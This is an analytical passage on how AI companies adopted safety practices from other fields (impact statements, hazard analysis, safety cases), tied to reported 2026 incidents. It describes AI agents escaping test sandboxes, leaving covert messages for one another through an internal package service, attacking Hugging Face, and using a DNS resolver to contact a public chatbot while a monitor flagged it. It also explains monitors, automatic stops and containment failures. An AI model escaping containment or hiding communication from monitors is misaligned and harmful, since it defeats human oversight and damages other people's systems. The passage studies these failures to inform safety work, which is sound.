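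Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, and again a few days later when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon, a young engineer, got more attention than 25 distinguished experts had got in *Science*. His colleagues' support may explain why his resignation made more of an impression than earlier ones, but so may the Hugging Face incident, since readers had just seen AI agents break into a real company. To tell how much his colleagues' support mattered, we would need to compare a similar resignation in a quiet year, backed by equally senior people.

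Later that month, Bengio, Altman and Amodei gave similar speeches to the UN Security Council. Few people would have expected that in 2014. The council had already heard about AI's risks, including from a co-founder of Anthropic in July 2023, and most of its members claimed to take them seriously. They disagreed about who should slow down, and a scientist's reputation does little to resolve that disagreement.

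### The October letter

The letter that more than 400 scientists published on 13 October was much narrower than the statement on extinction. The scientists asked for an international body to standardise how companies contain AI systems during testing and to keep a record of failures. Companies would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Nichols that he and others drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and computer security.

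The headline named Hinton and Bengio, though both had already signed many such letters. This was a mild form of Merton's Matthew effect, since Lie and his colleagues, who drafted the letter, got less attention. Computer security specialists have long studied how to contain hostile software, so the letter gave AI companies advice from a neighbouring field, signed by two of AI's most famous researchers.

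The idea can't have originated with Hinton and Bengio signing the letter, because Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" about two weeks earlier. The board would regulate the testing and release of models and collect incident reports. Lie said the reason for the letter was that AI models kept breaking out of containment. Hinton's and Bengio's signatures may help such a proposal survive, but the letter probably wouldn't have been written without the summer's incidents.

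A request to report containment failures is also easier for sceptics to accept. LeCun, for example, had blamed the Hugging Face incident on leaky sandboxes, and someone who agrees with him has as much reason as Bengio to want a record of which sandboxes leaked.

### When names were enough and when they were not

A rough comparison of the calls for a pause suggests that incidents did much more than respected sponsors to get companies to act. In March 2023, some of the most respected people in AI asked companies to pause, and none of the leading companies did. In the summer of 2026, by Nolan's account, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause some training while they investigated what their models had done. Sponsors had backed the advice both times, but by 2026 a company's own models had also broken into someone else's systems.

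The pauses of 2026 were also easier to accept because they were shorter than six months and covered only some of the work. The companies of 2026 employed many people who already believed that a model escaping its test environment was an early sign of something worse. Without such people, managers might have fixed the sandbox and carried on. Bostrom, Russell and others had spent years giving AI researchers a reason to see such an incident as a warning.

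Endorsements from eminent researchers alone have a poor record of getting legislation enacted. In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell publicly supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but the governor vetoed it. The bill also had a respected opponent in Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image database had helped start the deep-learning boom. She warned that it would harm the field, and much of the industry opposed it too.

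The governor then asked Li and two other experts to lead a group to advise on the subject. Their report recommended more transparency from AI companies, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53. AI had not yet caused a disaster in California or broken out of a test environment into another company's systems. So lawmakers can act without an accident, and a former opponent of a stronger bill may be a more useful sponsor than three of its supporters. But SB 53 left out some of the most burdensome parts of SB 1047, including the requirement that developers be able to fully shut down their models. Li's group may have made regulation acceptable, or SB 53 may have become law mainly because it required less.

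## Safety practices that AI took from other fields

Other fields had used impact statements, hazard analyses and safety cases for decades before anyone urged AI researchers to adopt them, and researchers have done so to very different degrees. These practices take more time than signing a letter about extinction, which takes a minute. An impact statement requires someone to write a page, a hazard analysis takes weeks, and a safety case requires holding back a training run until the argument for it is good enough.

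### Impact statements

In March 2018, Brent Hecht and other early-career computer scientists proposed that peer reviewers require computing researchers to describe both the potential benefits and the potential harms of their work. They complained that researchers described the benefits and left out the harms. A paper with worrying consequences could still be published if its authors disclosed them. The proposal came out within two weeks of the news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

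This had precedents. American federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements since 1970, and the National Science Foundation has long judged grant proposals partly on their "broader impacts". Hecht studied how people use computers, so for people training neural networks, the advice came from a neighbouring field.

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, although authors could say if they thought this did not apply to their work. No accident had prompted the rule, and no government was about to demand such statements. That year's programme chairs, who were established machine-learning researchers, made the rule. Because they were both respected sponsors and rule-makers, the case can't show whether the practice was adopted because of their standing or because it was compulsory.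 It does count against the view that a field needs an accident before it will adopt a safety practice.

Nearly 1,900 papers appeared that year, and several groups studied the statements. Most were short, often a single paragraph. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample and found that authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, some specifically and some very vaguely. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed authors, who disagreed about whether the exercise was worthwhile. Some saw it as one more burden on overworked people. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected all the statements, concluded that the conference needed better incentives and clearer guidance. These studies covered what authors wrote or felt, so they can't show whether anyone dropped or redesigned a project.

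The rule lasted one year. In 2021 NeurIPS only encouraged authors to discuss negative impacts, and gave them a checklist that also covered matters such as limitations and whether others could reproduce the results. This was partly a retreat, but the conference kept the ethics review that it had run alongside the statements in 2020. Ethics reviewers examined papers that raised concerns, and the conference could reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science was.

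ICML, another leading conference, began requiring impact statements in 2024. It also supplied a sentence for authors with nothing particular to report, stating that their work has many potential consequences but none they need to highlight. An author can therefore meet the requirement by pasting in that sentence, which takes even less effort than ticking through a surgical checklist without talking to anyone.

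### Hazard analysis

Aircraft designers try to work out what could go wrong before it does. They list what each system on a plane is for, ask what would happen if it failed or acted at the wrong moment, and demand more protection where the answer is worse. One common method, failure mode and effects analysis, goes through a design part by part. The team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the scores:

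priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

Engineers who run AI agents might score each possible failure by multiplying ratings for how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect. A server crash might score 3 × 8 × 2 = 48 and a hidden route to the internet 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. The engineers would then work on the hidden route first, although crashes are far more common. The ratings are guesses, but writing them down at least lets colleagues argue about them.

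This method can miss accidents in which every part works. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus touched down on a wet runway in Warsaw with too little weight on one set of wheels. Its software blocked some of the braking systems until it detected that the plane was on the ground, because using them in the air could be fatal. Detecting the landing took about nine seconds. The plane ran off the end of the runway and two people died, although the software had done what its designers specified.

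Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis for accidents that can happen even if nothing is broken. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls the dangerous process, and ask how each control could be unsafe.

Suppose a company trains AI agents in a sandbox. The loss to prevent is damage to other people's computers, and the hazard is that an agent in training can send messages to the internet. A monitoring program watches the agents and alerts staff, who can stop the job. Analysts would ask four questions about the control that lets staff stop the job.

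| How stopping the job could go wrong | What might happen | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does it when they should | The monitor overlooks a message hidden in a routine network request | Block such requests at the network |
| Somebody does it when they shouldn't | False alarms waste so much time that staff start ignoring alerts | Count false alarms and improve the monitor |
| It happens too late | Staff discuss the alert while the agent carries on | Stop the job first and investigate afterwards |
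| It ends too soon | A team with a deadline restarts the job before anyone has closed the gap | Require evidence of the repair before restarting |

They would then look for reasons. Staff might be slow, for example, because nobody is sure who may stop an expensive run.

A case very like the one in the third row happened at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that an agent working on a search task had access to a DNS resolver, the service that turns web names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job.

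A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that staff should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Staff either rated this alert as less urgent or did not follow the rule.

OpenAI has since made jobs stop automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. It has also built a central "Control Room" that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The Control Room fails safely, because the output also stops if it breaks down. The automatic stop probably matters more than the 35-second cutoff, because most of September's delay seems to have come before anyone gave the order.

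A competent team could have found these repairs after the accident without a formal method. Hazard analysis is supposed to find them before anyone is harmed, when people are less willing to pay for them.

### Why AI companies passed it over

In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology said that the methods AI companies were developing had "little to do with actual safety engineering". He pointed out that system safety, which engineers had refined for software in aviation and nuclear power, already offered ready-to-use methods. The companies focused on making the model's output more acceptable and reliable, but safety engineers had long known that reliable software can still be unsafe.

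The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports his point. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but they left messages for one another by writing files to an internal service that supplied software packages. They also reached the internet through that service. An engineer who checked only whether the service delivered packages correctly could have missed the danger.

But Dobbe also wrote that the real risks of complex models had nothing to do with "capabilities" or "intelligence". The incident is evidence against that claim, because less capable agents would probably have stayed where they were. He also thought licensing could never make such models safe, and he compared OpenAI to a peanut company that retested contaminated batches until they passed, and whose chief executive got 28 years in prison. The comparison is a good warning about testing but a poor way to win over OpenAI's engineers,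 who had to read through it to reach the advice they could use.

For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they handled the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and asked for their first reactions to the two methods described above. The practitioners' existing processes were disjointed and inconsistent, and the interviews suggested that the methods could give those processes a useful structure.

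The main barrier was the industry's pace, because an analysis that takes weeks is hard to fit into a culture of frequent releases. Someone also needs the time and authority to act on the findings. The practitioners' responses were also first reactions. Ontario's obstetricians agreed with the advice on caesareans but mostly carried on as before, and a practitioner who likes a diagram in an interview has committed to even less.

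No one of Russell's standing seems to have championed hazard analysis, which might explain why it has spread slowly. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, also came from outside AI but spread faster. In Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger trace it to cybersecurity and credit mixed teams, including social scientists and philosophers, with adapting it for AI. It needed less advocacy, perhaps because a red team can start on a finished model and have an embarrassing result within a week. OpenAI now uses groups of its strongest models to test its containment.

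Vallor and Luger would not be satisfied with hazard analysis alone, because they think safety needs people who understand how users get hurt. A hazard analysis covers only the harms that the people doing it can think of. Car designers who relied on dummies modelled on the average man produced cars that were more dangerous for women. Pulse oximeters, the monitors that anaesthetists adopted in the 1980s, missed dangerously low oxygen in some darker-skinned patients during the Covid pandemic.

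By late 2026 AI companies had adopted parts of the method but were under no general requirement to use it. A safety engineer would recognise OpenAI's layered barriers and automatic stops, and OpenAI says that emerging standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, inform its approach to risk.

### Safety cases in older industries

A hazard analysis supplies much of the evidence for a safety case. Where a regulator requires a safety case, the operator has to show why its plant is safe, and the inspector can reject its argument. Under a conventional rulebook, the inspector looks for broken rules instead.

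Britain developed safety cases largely after disasters. A reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957 and released radioactive material, and two years later Parliament passed a law requiring nuclear operators to have a licence. Safety cases became central to how operators satisfied the inspectors. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and they became compulsory in 1992.

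The railways followed in 1994. A serious crash had happened at Clapham Junction in 1988, but the new rules came with privatisation, when the government was about to let many companies run trains on the same tracks. Each company had to show that it could run trains safely. So an accident was not always the immediate trigger, even in the industries AI companies are now copying.

A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, whose safety case had been completed the previous year, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger it was supposed to find. They had treated the work as paperwork and assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

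### From a British institute to OpenAI

In 2024 Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and two colleagues set out four arguments that an AI developer could make in a safety case. The developer could argue that the system would be unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. If the system were too powerful for people to judge, the developer could argue that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

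The same year, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, began working on safety cases. Geoffrey Irving, who led its research, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He and several co-authors published a template for the first kind of argument, applied to cyberattacks. In the template, the developer claims that a model can't add much to the danger of cyberattacks, breaks this claim down into the attacks that would matter, and presents tests that the model failed as evidence. The developer also has to argue that a capable model would have been unlikely to fail the tests, since a model might do badly only because nobody had prompted it well.

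Some of the people doing this work then moved to the companies. Tomek Korbak, one of the template's co-authors, joined OpenAI. Jasmine Wang led a team at the institute, then returned to OpenAI in 2025 and co-led its safety cases programme, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Neither was famous, and they were more like the translators behind *Concrete Problems* than like Hinton.

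By August 2026 OpenAI had trouble making any of the four arguments. On 7 August it decided that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so it could no longer safely argue that the model was unable to do harm. The Hugging Face attack had shown gaps in its controls. OpenAI also did not think that training alone could yet make models trustworthy enough during research, which ruled out relying on other AI systems as well. That left the argument based on its controls as the one it could repair most quickly.

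On 28 September OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The details show some awareness of how safety cases go wrong. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that once a team has finished its case, someone else writes a "dissent report" looking for flaws in it, and the team has to reply. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a head of research then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Senior leaders are answerable for the case in their performance reviews.

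A dissent report might have improved the Nimrod's safety case, because someone would have had the job of assuming that the aircraft was dangerous. But OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it announced them, and the dissenter and the people with vetoes work for the company that wants the run to go ahead.

In early October OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust". In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three say that they acted within the company's norms and that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. An outsider can't tell who is right about their conduct. But OpenAI lost a leader of its safety cases programme within about two weeks of publishing the guidelines, and dissent reports are not much use if their authors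 are worried about being fired.

David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, also resigned. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wants AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant and blames their culture more than missing rules. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

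In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This change makes the paperwork harder to fake. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But the assessors are there by agreement with OpenAI, whereas a nuclear inspector can withhold permission.

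### A sponsor, an accident or expected regulation

The order of events in 2026 helps to separate the possible causes.

| Date | Event at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 28 May | Publishes a framework matching its practices to Californian and European rules |
| July | Agents escape a test and attack Hugging Face; OpenAI shuts them down on 20 July |
| Late July | Begins a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
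| 7 August | Decides that Astra may have critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | Announces the pause and new safeguards, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 20 September | An agent reaches an outside chatbot; training of the most capable models stops until 1 October |
| 28 September | Publishes guidelines for safety cases |
| 18 November | Describes safeguards and reviews for each stage from training to release |

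The accidents explain the pauses best. The first pause began within days of OpenAI discovering the attack, before its finding about Astra, and the second followed directly from the September escape. OpenAI gives the attack and the Astra finding as its reasons for the August changes, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI's conduct fits this explanation, although a company might prefer to say that it had learned from experience than that it feared a regulator. The changes were expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and it said that securing its research systems had been very costly and had caused major delays.

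Before the attack, OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every training run in which models used tools. Most of its safety framework dated from 2023, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), many of the dangers were theoretical. Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented misbehavior that might call for pausing training. But according to Nolan, Anthropic had also taken steps to pause some training that summer. This is consistent with incidents driving the pauses.

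Regulation better explains the earlier safety documents. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, and sixteen promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 came before the attack and explicitly addressed new laws. But neither the state laws nor the European rules obliged OpenAI to stop a training run. The state laws mostly require disclosure, and the European rules mainly concern models that companies put on the market.

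Expected regulation may have influenced the date of the safety-case guidelines. OpenAI published them the day before President Trump and six AI companies signed their accord on internal controls and audits, and about two weeks after the industry's leaders had called for a slowdown. The second pause was also under way, so the date alone can't show whether the pause or the expected regulation mattered more. OpenAI also had an interest in shaping any future rule. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's own incidents as a reason for stronger industry-wide standards, which would also bind its competitors.

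A sponsor is the weakest explanation of the timing. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had endorsed safety cases in *Science* in May 2024, more than two years earlier, and no eminent researcher newly took them up that summer. OpenAI's head of safety was leaving when the attack happened, as *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported on 11 July.

Experts had long agreed with much of the advice. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, including outside audits and risk assessments before release. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. Only six respondents, about 8%, worked in industry, and Uuk and colleagues had asked everyone to assume that the measures would be legally required and well run. Even so, expert doubts about feasibility can't have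 been the main reason for the wait for the 2026 changes.

The insiders do help to explain what OpenAI adopted. After its agents broke out of a sandbox, OpenAI could have just built a better one. It chose the safety case partly because Irving, Korbak, Wang and others had spent two years working out what one would look like for AI. OpenAI had also already moved some way in that direction. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, introduced reports on whether its safeguards left too much risk for a release. If the safety cases programme was well advanced before July, the accidents may have hastened a document that was coming anyway.

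An accident also reveals only some of a system's weaknesses. OpenAI spent the weeks after the July attack closing the routes its agents had used, and in September an agent found another one. The company added two independent barriers against that route only after that, and in October it announced that its most advanced models would train without internet access (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). A hazard analysis of the whole network in August might have led the company to the same measures a month sooner, if someone had thought of the resolver.
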